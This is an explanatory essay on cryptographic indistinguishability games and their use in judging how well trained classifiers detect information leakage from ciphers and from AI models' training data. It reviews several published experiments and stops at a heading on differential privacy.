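# Trained classifiers as tests of what AI models reveal: what successful and failed attacks show about information leakage

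## What does the indistinguishability game measure?

An indistinguishability game is a method from cryptography for measuring whether a system reveals information it should hide. A referee tosses a coin to choose between two possibilities, the system produces an output under the chosen one, and an adversary guesses from the output which one was chosen. If the adversary guesses right more than half the time, over enough rounds to rule out luck, the output must contain information about the choice. Cryptographers have defined the security of ciphers with such games since the early 1980s. People who audit AI models use them too, and the adversary is often a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort its inputs into two classes.

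Suppose a hospital has trained a language model on patients' letters, and an auditor has to find out whether the model reveals them. The model may have memorised a letter, meaning that training on it left a trace in the model's behaviour; in the plainest case, the model can reproduce the letter word for word. Or somebody may have deliberately planted a secret in the model. The auditor can't find either by reading the model's billions of numerical weights, so they have to run tests. In membership inference, the auditor (or an attacker) guesses whether a given record was in the training data. An auditor with access to the training process can also plant a canary, a record added to the training data only to measure its leakage afterwards.

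Each of these tests produces a success rate, and rates of 70% and 50% are both easy to misread. The cryptographic game helps show why, because its definitions are exact.

### The game, move by move

The standard version is the IND-CPA game, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. Calderon, Johansson and Günlü (2026), in *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning*, state it for public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of a matching secret key can decrypt:

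1. The challenger generates the two keys and gives the public one to the adversary.
2. The adversary picks two messages of equal length and hands them over.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin, encrypts the first message or the second accordingly, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses which message the challenger encrypted, and wins if the guess is right.

The messages have equal length because encryption does not try to hide length. "Chosen plaintext" means that the adversary can encrypt any message it likes and study the result. When the two parties share a single secret key, the adversary has no public key to encrypt with, so Bellare and Rogaway, in *Symmetric Encryption*, let it submit many pairs of messages and choose each pair after seeing the earlier ciphertexts. The challenger tosses one coin at the start to decide whether to encrypt the left-hand or the right-hand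 message of every pair.

The adversary writes both messages and has only one bit left to find out. The definition is this strict because weaker ones would count leaky ciphers as secure. If a cipher only had to keep anyone from recovering the key, an adversary might still recover the message without it. Keeping anyone from recovering the message isn't enough either, because part of the message might still leak. Bellare and Rogaway imagine a client who sends a broker a string of bits, one per stock, with 1 for buy. An eavesdropper who learns only the first bit knows what the client is doing with the first stock, and one who learns only the sum of the bits knows how many stocks the client is buying. The game covers every such feature without having to list them, since an adversary that can extract some feature of a message can submit two messages that differ in that feature and tell which one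 was encrypted.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984) proved a version of this intuition in *Probabilistic Encryption*. They split the adversary into a "message-finder", which looks for a promising pair of messages, and a "line-tapper", which tries to tell their encryptions apart. They showed that if no efficient message-finder and line-tapper can succeed together, the system is semantically secure, which means that seeing the ciphertext does not noticeably improve an efficient adversary's guess about any property of the message.

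A scheme can fail the game even when its underlying cipher is unbroken. Electronic codebook mode encrypts a message block by block, and under a given key the same block of text always becomes the same block of ciphertext. Bellare and Rogaway describe a missile command that uses this mode and only ever sends "fire" or "don't fire". An eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext and then a missile launch can read every later order without knowing the key. In the game, the adversary submits one message with two identical blocks and one with two different blocks. It wins every time by checking whether the blocks of the ciphertext it receives match.

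### Advantage

Write p1 for the probability that the adversary answers 1 when the coin fell on 1, and p0 for the probability that it answers 1 when the coin fell on 0. The adversary's advantage is the difference between them:

advantage = p1 − p0

Because the coin is fair, the adversary's accuracy is ½·p1 + ½·(1 − p0), which equals ½ + ½·(p1 − p0). So the same quantity is also

advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1

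An adversary that always answers 1 has p1 = p0 = 1, so its advantage is zero. An adversary that answers at random also has an advantage of zero. The adversary against electronic codebook mode has an advantage of 1. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to an advantage of 0.1. An adversary that is wrong 55% of the time has an advantage of −0.1, and reversing its answers changes that to 0.1, so an adversary that is consistently wrong more than half the time also exposes a leak.

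In membership inference, these two probabilities are called the true positive rate, which is the share of members (records in the training data) that the adversary calls members, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it calls members. The advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has an advantage of 0.2 and, with equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 60%.

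No cipher with a short key can hold every adversary's advantage to exactly zero, because an adversary can guess the key and will, very rarely, be right. The definition of IND-CPA security therefore allows a "negligible" advantage. Let λ be the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. A function of λ is negligible if, for every polynomial, it eventually falls below one divided by that polynomial and stays there. For example, 2^−λ is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if every efficient adversary (one whose running time is at most polynomial in λ) wins with a probability of at most ½ plus a negligible amount.

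That definition needs a family of ciphers with longer and longer keys. A trained AI model is a single object with no λ to increase, so an auditor can't really use "negligible" in this sense. Concrete security fits better because it bounds the advantage an adversary can get with a given amount of computing time and number of queries. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, compared four definitions of chosen-plaintext security in these terms and found some stronger than others, though analysis that ignores polynomial factors treats all four as equivalent.

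### The best possible guess

An advantage belongs to one particular adversary. To measure the leak itself, take the best adversary there could be, with no limit on its computing power. Let D0 and D1 be the probability distributions of what the adversary sees when the coin falls on 0 and on 1. The total variation distance between them, which Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, defines under the name of statistical distance, has two equivalent forms:

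TV = ½ · Σ |D0(x) − D1(x)| = the largest value of D1(S) − D0(S) over all sets S of outcomes

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The right-hand form is already a guessing game. Call any procedure that guesses which of two sources produced what it sees a distinguisher. If it tosses no coins of its own, it amounts to a set S, namely the outcomes on which it answers 1. Its p1 is D1(S), its p0 is D0(S), and its advantage is the difference, which can never exceed TV. To reach TV, the distinguisher puts into S every outcome that is likelier under D1 than under D0. Tossing extra coins doesn't help, because a randomised distinguisher only gets an average of the advantages of the sets it chooses among. Turning the advantage back into accuracy gives

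best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

and every classifier that anyone trains on the problem has a true accuracy at or below this figure.

A small example makes the gap visible. Two sources each produce one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under D0 | Probability under D1 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | D0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | D0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | D1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | D1 |

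The differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. They add up to 0.8, and the TV is half of that, 0.4. The best distinguisher follows the last column and is right 70% of the time.

Suppose a distinguisher sees only whether the outcome is in the pair {1, 3} or the pair {2, 4}. D0 produces 1 or 3 with probability 0.6, and D1 does so with probability 0.4. Answering "D0" on 1 or 3 and "D1" otherwise gives an accuracy of 60%, and no other rule using only this information does better. Now suppose a distinguisher sees only whether the outcome is in the pair {1, 4}. Both sources produce 1 or 4 exactly half the time, so this distinguisher gets 50% whatever rule it follows, and more data won't help. A million rounds would typically put its measured accuracy within about a tenth of a percentage point of 50%, even though the TV is still 0.4.

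An auditor who ran only the 60% test could correctly report that the TV is at least 0.2, while one who ran only the 50% test could report just that it is at least zero, which is true of any two sources.

The TV also depends on how much the adversary sees. If it sees two independent draws from the same source instead of one, the TV in this example rises to 0.5 and the best accuracy rises to 75%. The distinguisher that can only tell whether a draw is in {1, 4} or {2, 3} stays at 50% however many draws it gets. A leakage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with what the adversary saw.

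With four outcomes, anyone can fill in the table and compute the TV by hand. For the hospital's model, D0 and D1 would be the distributions of its outputs after training without and with a given letter. Nobody can write those distributions down, so the auditor has only samples from them and a classifier's accuracy on those samples.

### Leakage that no efficient adversary can find

Total variation distance (TV) ignores how much computation it takes to tell two sources apart. If it is close to zero, the sources are statistically indistinguishable, and even an adversary with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess which source a sample came from. Computational indistinguishability is a weaker property. It requires only that no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage, so the two distributions can still differ almost completely.

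The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, an efficient deterministic procedure that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of m bits. No efficient adversary can tell this string from truly random bits. The lecture notes for University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, show how far the output is from random. There are only 2^k seeds, so the generator can produce at most 2^k of the 2^m possible strings. Suppose a distinguisher answers "generator" whenever some seed yields the string it is given. It is always right about the generator's output, and it is wrong about a truly random string with probability at most 2^(k−m), so its advantage is at least 1 − 2^(k−m).

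For a generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, the TV is at least 1 − 2^−128. But a distinguisher that works by brute force has to try up to 2^128 seeds, which would take about ten trillion years on a machine that checked a billion billion every second. The tests that somebody could actually run find nothing. The University of Ottawa notes point out that efficient indistinguishability already implies that no single bit of the output has a substantial bias and no pair of bits a substantial correlation, because an efficient distinguisher could check for either. A classifier that scores 50% on such strings therefore does as well as any feasible program can, even though the TV is almost 1.

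Goldreich illustrates the same idea with a coin. Alice tosses it and Bob has to call it before it lands. If Bob calls before the toss, he is right half the time. He is still right only half the time if he calls while the coin is in the air, because although its motion already determines the result, he can't measure that motion well enough. Accurate instruments wouldn't help him if he had no time to process their readings, but he might do much better on the same toss if they were connected to a powerful enough computer.

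Cryptographers settled for the computational standard because the statistical one requires keys too long to be practical. Perfect secrecy, where even an adversary with unlimited computing power learns nothing new from the ciphertext, is achievable, but Bellare and Rogaway note that it takes a key as long as all the data the parties will ever encrypt. The shift is visible in the wording of the founding papers. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, opened with an adversary who cannot obtain "any information" about the message, while the 1984 journal version refers to what is "efficiently computable".

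### Every adversary, and the one in the test

IND-CPA security is a claim about all efficient adversaries, but a test runs only one of them. The test can refute the claim if its adversary wins, but it can't prove the claim if its adversary loses, because the other adversaries remain untried.

Cryptographers use proofs to rule out adversaries they haven't tested. Goldwasser and Micali showed how to convert any adversary that beats their scheme into a procedure for deciding quadratic residuosity, a problem in number theory that they assumed to be intractable. If that assumption holds, no efficient adversary can beat the scheme, however it operates. In AI training, differential privacy provides a similar guarantee, a proven limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a program's output. An experiment with a classifier includes no proof that covers untested adversaries.

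*Memorization for Good* (2023), which recasts the IND-CPA game as a classification problem, reasons that a model with more than 50% accuracy must be learning something from the ciphertext. This is correct if the accuracy is higher than chance would explain. The paper also argues that if Eve, the eavesdropper, cannot win the game, she cannot decrypt ciphertexts either. That holds as long as "Eve" stands for every efficient adversary. A single trained model's failure does not show that the ciphertexts are secure, because another adversary may still win.

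A trained network may also have less access than the definition allows. Calderon and colleagues call theirs strictly weaker than the standard IND-CPA adversary because it receives ciphertexts but not the public key, and it learns from a fixed set of examples instead of choosing its queries as it goes. If such a network scores 50%, a better network might still have won on the same ciphertexts, and so might a simple program that had the public key.

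## How does a trained classifier play the game against encryption schemes?

Encryption schemes are convenient targets for a trained classifier because the experimenter holds the key and can produce as many ciphertexts as they like, each labelled with the kind of message it encrypts. For many schemes, cryptographers already know whether a classifier should be able to tell those kinds apart. A classifier trained on these labelled samples is a learned distinguisher. *Cryptanalysis via Machine Learning Based Information Theoretic Metrics* (Kim, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one to audit any encryption scheme.

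### From the game to a training set

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Pick one key and use it for every encryption.
2. Prepare two groups of messages. Those in one group consist entirely of zeros, and those in the other are random bits, drawn afresh each time.
3. Encrypt all the messages and label each ciphertext 0 (zeros) or 1 (random). Kim and colleagues made 100,000 ciphertexts for training and 20,000 for testing, half from each group.
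4. Train a neural network on the training ciphertexts and their labels.
5. Let the network guess the labels of the test ciphertexts, and count how often it is right.

For each ciphertext, the network outputs a number q between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the message was random. The penalty is −log q if the message was random and −log(1 − q) if it was all zeros. A network that always outputs ½ has a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, per ciphertext. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the average penalty, called the binary cross-entropy, over up to 1,000 passes through the data. In the test, any q above ½ counts as a guess of "random".

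A large network can reach a low penalty on the training data by memorising the labels of 100,000 ciphertexts, so the score comes from separate test data.

The classifier test is narrower than the IND-CPA game because the experimenter fixes two groups of messages before training starts, while the adversary in the game may search for the two messages the scheme hides worst. Kim and colleagues chose zeros and random bits because these groups are as far apart as possible, and they note that any other two groups would also work. A scheme that leaks only on some other pair of messages could pass this test.

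### What the networks found

Kim and colleagues used a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, and a large one, with four hidden layers of 600. They first checked the classifier at the two extremes of secrecy. It was right 100% of the time on unencrypted messages and 50.36% of the time on the one-time pad, which is perfectly secret. They then tested three standard ciphers: AES, its predecessor DES, and the public-key system RSA.

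| Scheme | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| AES in electronic codebook mode (AES-ECB) | 100% | 100% |
| DES | 100% | 100% |
| Plain RSA | 100% | 100% |
| AES in counter mode (AES-CTR) | 49.98% | 50.51% |
| DES with random padding | 50.32% | 50.03% |
| RSA with random padding | 50.2% | 49.45% |
| AES-CTR, counter reset | 75.25% | 98.92% |
| RSA, padding reused | 61.23% | 99.5% |

Perfect scores against AES-ECB, plain DES and plain RSA are easy to achieve because these schemes are deterministic. Under one key, every message of zeros becomes the same ciphertext. The network only has to recognise that string, which makes up half of its training data, and a one-line program could do the same. In plain RSA the string is itself all zeros, because RSA raises the message to a positive power and zero to any positive power is zero.

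The scores near 50% are all compatible with random guessing. With 20,000 guesses, luck typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.35 percentage points, so 50.51% and 49.45% are both unremarkable.

In the last two rows, the cipher is sound but the user has made a mistake. Counter mode encrypts a running counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits, called the keystream. It then combines the keystream with the message by XOR, which flips each message bit where the keystream has a 1. A message of zeros flips nothing, so its ciphertext is the keystream itself. If the counter returns to its starting value, the keystream repeats, and so do the ciphertexts of zeros. Kim and colleagues reset the counter after 100,000 encryptions, and their large network reached 98.92%. They made the equivalent mistake with RSA by using the same random padding for training and test messages, and got 99.5%.

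### What "empirical bound" can mean here

Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the results "can provide a useful empirical bound". This is right for the broken schemes. Barring luck, an accuracy of 98.92% means that the best adversary's advantage is at least about 0.978. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of about zero for the schemes where accuracy was near 50%.

In their discussion section, Kim and colleagues go further and credit the classifier with "confirming CPA secure schemes to be secure". The classifier did not confirm this. All the evidence for the security of padded RSA and AES-CTR existed before anyone trained a network on them, and Kim and colleagues stress that they did not expect their classifier to break schemes of this sort. A few paragraphs later, they acknowledge that promising results from their tests do not formally guarantee security, which contradicts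 the word "confirming". It is fairer to say that the classifier gave the expected answer on schemes whose answer was already known, which makes it a reasonable way to detect gross mistakes.

The difference between a failed attack and a proof of security matters most for new schemes. Kim and colleagues also tested HUNCC, which mixes data across several channels and encrypts only some of them. With eight channels, one of them encrypted, and the same mixing matrix throughout, the classifier was right 100% of the time. When one channel carried either zeros or random bits and the other seven always carried random data, two networks scored 49.09% and 50.01%. HUNCC has been proven secure in this restricted case, provided the underlying cipher is secure. Without that proof, the two scores would show only that these networks had failed to tell the messages apart.

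Cryptographers put some weight on failed attacks. As Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a statement about their own work, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But those attempts come from many people using different methods over many years, and even they can miss things. In the same statement, the companies disclosed that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses "have always existed", which means the affected systems were already weak when earlier tests found nothing wrong with them.

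### A more careful version of the test

Calderon and colleagues repeated the procedure with more data and proper statistics. On each scheme, they trained a small and a large network much like Kim's, and a small and a large "residual" network, in which some connections skip a layer. For each class, every network got 500,000 ciphertexts for training, 100,000 for deciding when to stop training, and 100,000 for the test. They ran everything three times with fresh keys and pooled the results.

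They used a binomial test to decide whether an accuracy differed from 50%. The test gives the probability that guessing would land at least that far from 50%, and they set the threshold at 1%. With 45 such tests, guessing alone would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time, so they divided the threshold by 45 (the Bonferroni correction). The correction mattered in another experiment, where they encrypted messages twice with two different ciphers. One network there reached 50.18%, with a probability of 0.0045 under guessing. Luck would produce roughly that result among 90 tests, and the corrected threshold ruled it out, whereas the original 1% threshold would have let it through.

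They also included a chi-squared test as a baseline that needs no training. It counts how often each byte value occurs in a ciphertext and guesses "zeros" if the counts are too uneven for random data.

| Scheme | Small | Large | Small residual | Large residual | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RSA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.45% |
| RSA with random padding | 49.96% | 49.95% | 49.98% | 49.97% | 50.00% |
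| ML-KEM | 50.01% | 49.92% | 49.99% | 50.08% | 49.99% |
| HQC | 50.04% | 49.97% | 50.07% | 49.96% | 50.01% |
| AES-CTR, reset every 1,000 | 82.24% | 99.85% | 97.09% | 99.88% | 49.97% |
| AES-CTR, reset every 10,000 | 53.80% | 77.27% | 54.68% | 98.16% | 50.03% |
| RC4 | 50.12% | 50.13% | 50.12% | 50.16% | 50.00% |

The chi-squared test misses the counter resets completely because each ciphertext still looks random on its own. The flaw shows only when the same ciphertexts of zeros repeat. The networks can detect this repetition because they train on many ciphertexts at once.

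The row for a reset every 10,000 encryptions shows how much a result can depend on the network. There are at most 10,000 different ciphertexts of zeros, while a random 16-byte message can produce any of 2^128. A program that kept a list of the 10,000 would almost never be wrong, so the total variation distance is almost exactly 1. The small network's 53.80% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of 0.076, which is a valid lower bound on that distance but only about a thirteenth of it. An auditor who tried only the small network would have reported a small leak in a scheme that leaks almost everything this test can measure.

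RC4 is an old stream cipher, once common in Wi-Fi, with a slightly uneven keystream. In the best-known example, the second byte is zero about two times in 256 instead of one. That bias alone would let a perfect distinguisher reach about 50.2% accuracy, so the networks, at 50.12% to 50.16%, detected a good part of a very small leak. The probability of getting such results by guessing is below 10^−37. Calderon and colleagues could be this sure because they used far more data for RC4 than for the other schemes, with five million training and five million test ciphertexts per class. At the sample size used for the other schemes, accuracy had to reach about 50.24% to be significant, so a leak the size of RC4's would not have been distinguishable from chance.

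That limits what the ML-KEM and HQC rows can show. US standards bodies selected both schemes for key exchange that should withstand quantum computers. Since neither scheme lets the user choose the secret it transmits, Calderon and colleagues tested the public-key encryption inside each. All eight network scores are within 0.08 percentage points of 50%, which they rightly describe as consistent with security. The scores also don't measure resistance to other types of attack. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic has found a quantum algorithm against the family of problems behind ML-KEM. The algorithm is not a practical threat, because at ML-KEM's actual size it needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves infeasible. But it implies that scaling the scheme up would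 add much less quantum security than cryptographers had believed. The discovery didn't change ML-KEM's ciphertexts, so the classifier would still score about 50% on them.

### An easy win that the networks missed

The clearest failure in Calderon and colleagues' paper comes from an experiment on hybrid schemes, which combine the secrets from two key-exchange methods so that the result stays safe as long as one of the methods does. To test a pair of methods, they gave the network two ciphertexts side by side, which it had to classify as carrying the same secret or two unrelated ones.

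For one pair they deliberately chose components with no security. One half was a value encrypted with plain RSA, and the other was an unencrypted value. The four networks averaged between 49.91% and 50.07%, so by this test the pair looks as secure as ML-KEM.

Yet anybody with the RSA public key can win almost every time. They encrypt the visible value and compare the result with the RSA ciphertext. Plain RSA is deterministic, so a match means that the ciphertext encrypts the visible value. They err only when two unrelated values happen to coincide, which gives an accuracy of 1 − 2^(−ℓ−1) for values of ℓ bits.

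The network never received this key, which is one reason it is strictly weaker than an IND-CPA adversary. To win without the key, the network would have had to learn the RSA operation for that key from examples alone, and nothing in its training made that likely. Calderon and colleagues say the result does not imply security for this pair and present it as a limitation of the method.

Their other example is a theoretical scheme, Π_AES, which uses ordinary AES encryption but publishes the secret key as the "public key". Anybody can then decrypt everything. But the ciphertexts are the same as those of ordinary AES with a hidden key, so a network that receives only ciphertexts would stay at chance. More training data would not help, because the network would still lack the key.

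They also constructed the opposite case by starting with a scheme from which nobody can recover a random message and adding one bit to each ciphertext that reveals whether the message was all zeros. A classifier can win almost every round by reading that bit, but recovering a random message is as hard as before. So neither a high score nor a score of 50% in this test shows whether an attacker can read messages.

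Simple methods can beat the networks even without extra information. On pairs of RC4 ciphertext and plaintext, the networks scored 50.04% to 50.06%, while the untrained chi-squared test scored 50.19%. This is probably because a zero byte in the keystream leaves the message byte unchanged, so the same byte appears in both halves of the pair and a byte count detects the repetition.

### A test that no cipher could fail

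Unlike Calderon and colleagues, Dani, Nakka and Saxena are not cautious about their null results in *A Machine Learning-Based Framework for Assessing Cryptographic Indistinguishability of Lightweight Block Ciphers*. Their framework, MIND-Crypt, tests SPECK32/64 and SIMON32/64, two small ciphers that the US National Security Agency designed for cheap devices. Both encrypt 32 bits at a time under a 64-bit key by repeating a simple scrambling step, called a round, 22 times in SPECK and 32 times in SIMON.

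Dani and colleagues encrypted two messages that differ in a single bit repeatedly under one key. They trained four types of network on ten million of the ciphertexts and tested them on another million. One type was a design that the cryptographer Aron Gohr had used successfully against shortened versions of SPECK. The experiment covered the full ciphers and versions with fewer rounds. All sixteen accuracies were between 49.93% and 50.03%, and several of the networks had learned to give the same answer to every ciphertext.

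They say this shows the inherent robustness of the ciphers' designs, "even under round-reduced conditions", and "not a deficiency of ML techniques".

The published setup does not support that reading. What follows is an inference from the setup, and Dani and colleagues do not make it themselves. They used cipher block chaining (CBC), a mode that first combines the message with a random string, the initialisation vector or IV. For a message of one block, the ciphertext is

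ciphertext = E(message XOR IV)

where E is the cipher under the fixed key. The IV is uniformly random, meaning that all 2^32 values are equally likely. Combining it with any fixed message by XOR just reorders those values, so the input to E is uniformly random too. And E is a block cipher, which maps each input to a different output, so it reorders them again. Whatever the message was, all 2^32 ciphertexts are equally likely.

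The sender normally transmits the IV with the ciphertext, because the recipient needs it to decrypt. Dani and colleagues withheld it from the networks so that they would learn from the ciphertext alone. But without the IV, the two messages produce the same distribution of ciphertexts (a total variation distance of zero), so every possible distinguisher scores 50%.

The argument relies only on SPECK and SIMON being block ciphers, so it also holds for a cipher with one round. It holds even if E does nothing, in which case the "ciphertext" is the message XOR the IV, and anyone who saw the IV could read the message. This test would therefore have given the same clean result with no encryption as it did for SPECK.

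*NeuralCPA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different test design, with a network built specifically for the chosen-plaintext game. The network won between 51% and 76.4% of the time against reduced-round versions of nine block ciphers, including SPECK and SIMON. The number of rounds makes a large difference, so this doesn't directly contradict Dani and colleagues' numbers, although their test would have given 50% at any number of rounds.

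### The 53.72% that came from repeats

Dani and colleagues got one result above chance. They made the problem easier by cutting the randomness of the IV from 32 bits to 16, which left only 65,536 possible ciphertexts for each message. They then trained a network on 5,000 ciphertexts of each message and tested it on 100,000, and it was right 53.72% of the time.

Because there were so few possible ciphertexts, 5,307 of the 70,023 distinct ciphertexts in the test set had also appeared in the training data. The network classified 53.58% of the 70,023 correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49.90% once Dani and colleagues removed the repeats. It had memorised the ciphertexts it was trained on and did no better than chance on the rest.

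This corrected the first version of the paper, in which Dani, Nakka and Saxena (2024) had reported accuracies of about 99% and concluded that SPECK "may be fundamentally compromised". One warning sign was that the accuracy was about the same whether the cipher ran for 5 rounds or for all 22, although extra rounds ought to make a cipher much harder to attack. Another was that a network trained under one key dropped to 50% accuracy under a different key. The accuracy recovered only when they trained a new classifier on ciphertexts made with the new key.

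Memorisation accounts for these accuracies almost exactly. A classifier that only memorised its training data would be right about every ciphertext it had seen and would guess at random on the others. If each message has 65,536 equally likely ciphertexts, the share seen after n samples per message is about 1 − e^(−n/65,536), and the classifier's accuracy is ½ plus half that share. The last two columns give the accuracies in the 2024 version for a new key.

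| Samples per message | Share already met | Accuracy of a list | Reported, 5 rounds | Reported, 22 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7.3% | 53.7% | 53.72% | 53.57% |
| 10,000 | 14.2% | 57.1% | 56.93% | 57.21% |
| 100,000 | 78.3% | 89.1% | 89.14% | 89.13% |
| 200,000 | 95.3% | 97.6% | 97.59% | 97.61% |
| 290,000 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.41% | 99.41% |

The formula uses no information about SPECK, yet it matches every reported figure to within about 0.2 percentage points. So Dani and colleagues drew opposite conclusions about the same cipher from two experiments, neither of which measured the cipher's strength.

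The 99% does partly reflect a real weakness, because a scheme with 16-bit IVs is insecure. In the IND-CPA game, the adversary may ask for encryptions under the key in use, so filling a list is a legitimate way to win. Kim's and Calderon's networks detected the reset counters in much the same way, by recognising repeated ciphertexts, and those results are counted as successes. The weakness comes from the IVs, and the same list would work just as well against any other cipher with 32-bit blocks.

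An accuracy of 99.41% on this kind of data is possible only if the two messages almost never share a ciphertext. The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.98, which means the scheme leaks nearly as much as a scheme can. Yet the network's accuracy was 49.90%, no better than chance, on ciphertexts it had not seen before.

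## How does the game change when the target is an AI model?

When the target is an AI model, the training data takes the place of the message and the trained model that of the ciphertext. The adversary gets the model, or only its answers to queries, and guesses which of two training sets produced the model. The two sets differ in one record, or each contains a different planted secret. Advantage and total variation distance work as they do for ciphers. But a model has no decryption key, and it has to be useful to the same people it might leak to, so nobody can demand the near-zero advantage that cryptographers demand of a cipher.

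### A model used as a ciphertext

In one published system, the trained model is itself the ciphertext. In *Memorization for Good*, Stevens and Su encrypt a text by training GPT-2, a small public language model, until it reproduces the text word for word. The sender transmits the change in the model's weights, and the recipient applies it to another copy of GPT-2 and reads the text. An eavesdropper could do the same, so the sender also uses a secret key. The key selects 10,000 directions in which training may move the model's 124 million weights, and the ciphertext is 10,000 numbers, one per direction. An eavesdropper without the key doesn't know which directions the numbers refer to.

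Stevens and Su played the IND-CPA game against this system with five types of classifier. One message was always a news article, and the other was a second news article, a medical abstract, random words or random bytes. For each pair they trained on 800 ciphertexts and tested on 200. Every classifier ran once on all 10,000 numbers and once on six summary figures, such as their mean and maximum.

The original system lost the game. When the second message was random bytes, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a ciphertext the label of the most similar ones in its training data, scored 50% on the full ciphertexts and 100% on the six figures. Anyone can calculate those figures from the 10,000 numbers in a full ciphertext, so the classifier had all the information it needed even when it scored 50%.

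Stevens and Su then changed the training to make the ciphertexts of different messages look alike. With the more effective of their two changes, only one of 40 tests beat chance, with 58% accuracy. They count this as a win for the attacker and conclude that the system is not yet semantically secure. That one win is weak evidence for their conclusion, because at their 5% threshold guessing alone would produce one or two wins in 40 tests. The other 39 results are also weak evidence that the system is secure. With 200 test ciphertexts, accuracy had to reach about 56.5% to count as beating chance, so each test was more likely to miss an advantage of 0.1 than to detect it.

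### Who picks the record

The hospital's model has no key, and the attacker wants to know whether a particular letter was in its training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned this question into a game:

1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin.
3. Depending on the coin, the challenger draws either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the population.
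4. The adversary receives this record, the model, the number n and a description of the population, and guesses where the record came from.

The fresh record comes from the whole population, so it may by chance be one the model was trained on. The game allows this because excluding such records, though it seems more natural, would let the adversary beat chance without using the model. In an example like one in *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), half of all the letters in the population are the same appointment reminder. Almost every training set contains the reminder, so with the exclusion a fresh record would almost never be one. An adversary that answers "member" whenever it sees the reminder would have an advantage of nearly 0.5, and none of that would be leakage from the model.

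Salem and colleagues collected the games that researchers had published by August 2022 and found variants whose small differences change what they measure. They also rewrote Yeom's game in a form closer to IND-CPA. The challenger draws n − 1 records and two further candidates, and the coin decides which candidate completes the training set. The adversary sees one candidate and guesses whether it went in. In IND-CPA the adversary writes both messages, whereas here it has no say in either training set. Other games give it more control:

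| Game | Who picks the target record | Who picks the other records | Whose risk it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom's membership game | Chance | Chance | An average record |
| Membership game with a chosen target | The adversary | Chance | The most exposed record, in an average training set |
| Strong membership inference | The auditor | The auditor, who tells the adversary | One particular record in one particular training set |
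| Differential privacy game | The adversary | The adversary | The most exposed record in the worst training set |

The differential privacy game is the closest match to IND-CPA. In it, the adversary controls everything except the coin flip and the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and any added noise.

Salem and colleagues prove that a successful attack in Yeom's game carries over to the differential privacy game with the same advantage. However, a training procedure that resists attacks in Yeom's game may still fail in the differential privacy game. For example, a procedure might behave well unless the training data contains one very rare record, which it copies into the model. Random draws hardly ever include that record, so the advantage in Yeom's game is close to zero. In the differential privacy game, the adversary picks the records, so it can choose that one and win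 every time.

The games also differ in what the adversary can access. In a black-box game it can only query the model, while in a white-box game it also has the weights. Most published games don't limit the adversary's computing power, so its best possible advantage is a total variation distance.

### Why a useful model cannot keep everything secret

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. His standard is very close to semantic security. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet Dalenius's standard.

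In her example, a person's exact height is a secret. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an attacker already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker looks up the average and learns Gross's height, whether or not Gross is in the database.

The general proof works the same way. If a database is useful, its answers contain something that its users could not have predicted. Somebody who knows the data can turn those answers into random-looking bits, use them as a key to encrypt a secret about a person in the data, and give the encrypted secret to the attacker. The attacker can't read it without the key, but can get the key by asking the database ordinary questions. A cipher avoids this problem because the ciphertext doesn't have to be useful to an eavesdropper, whereas with a database, Dwork points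 out, the legitimate user and the attacker are the same person and receive the same answers.

Dwork and Naor (2010) write in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They concede that the attacker in their proof is "arguably contrived", and they don't think the result is a reason to give up on limiting disclosure.

Dwork's solution was to compare what happens with and without one person's record. The attacker learns Gross's height in both cases, so her record isn't the cause. The games in the table make the same kind of comparison, but even there, requiring a negligible advantage is too strict. Suppose that swapping one record changes the distribution of trained models by a total variation distance of at most τ. Swapping all n records, one at a time, then changes it by at most nτ. If τ is negligible, so is nτ for any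 training set of realistic size, and the hospital would get practically the same model from its letters as from n blank pages. So if the model has learned much from the letters, an adversary can have an advantage of roughly 1/n or more on some pair of training sets that differ in one record.

An advantage of 1/n can still allow a serious privacy breach. If a program publishes one of the hospital's million letters at random, the total variation distance for any single letter is one in a million, but every run completely exposes some patient.

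### Differential privacy

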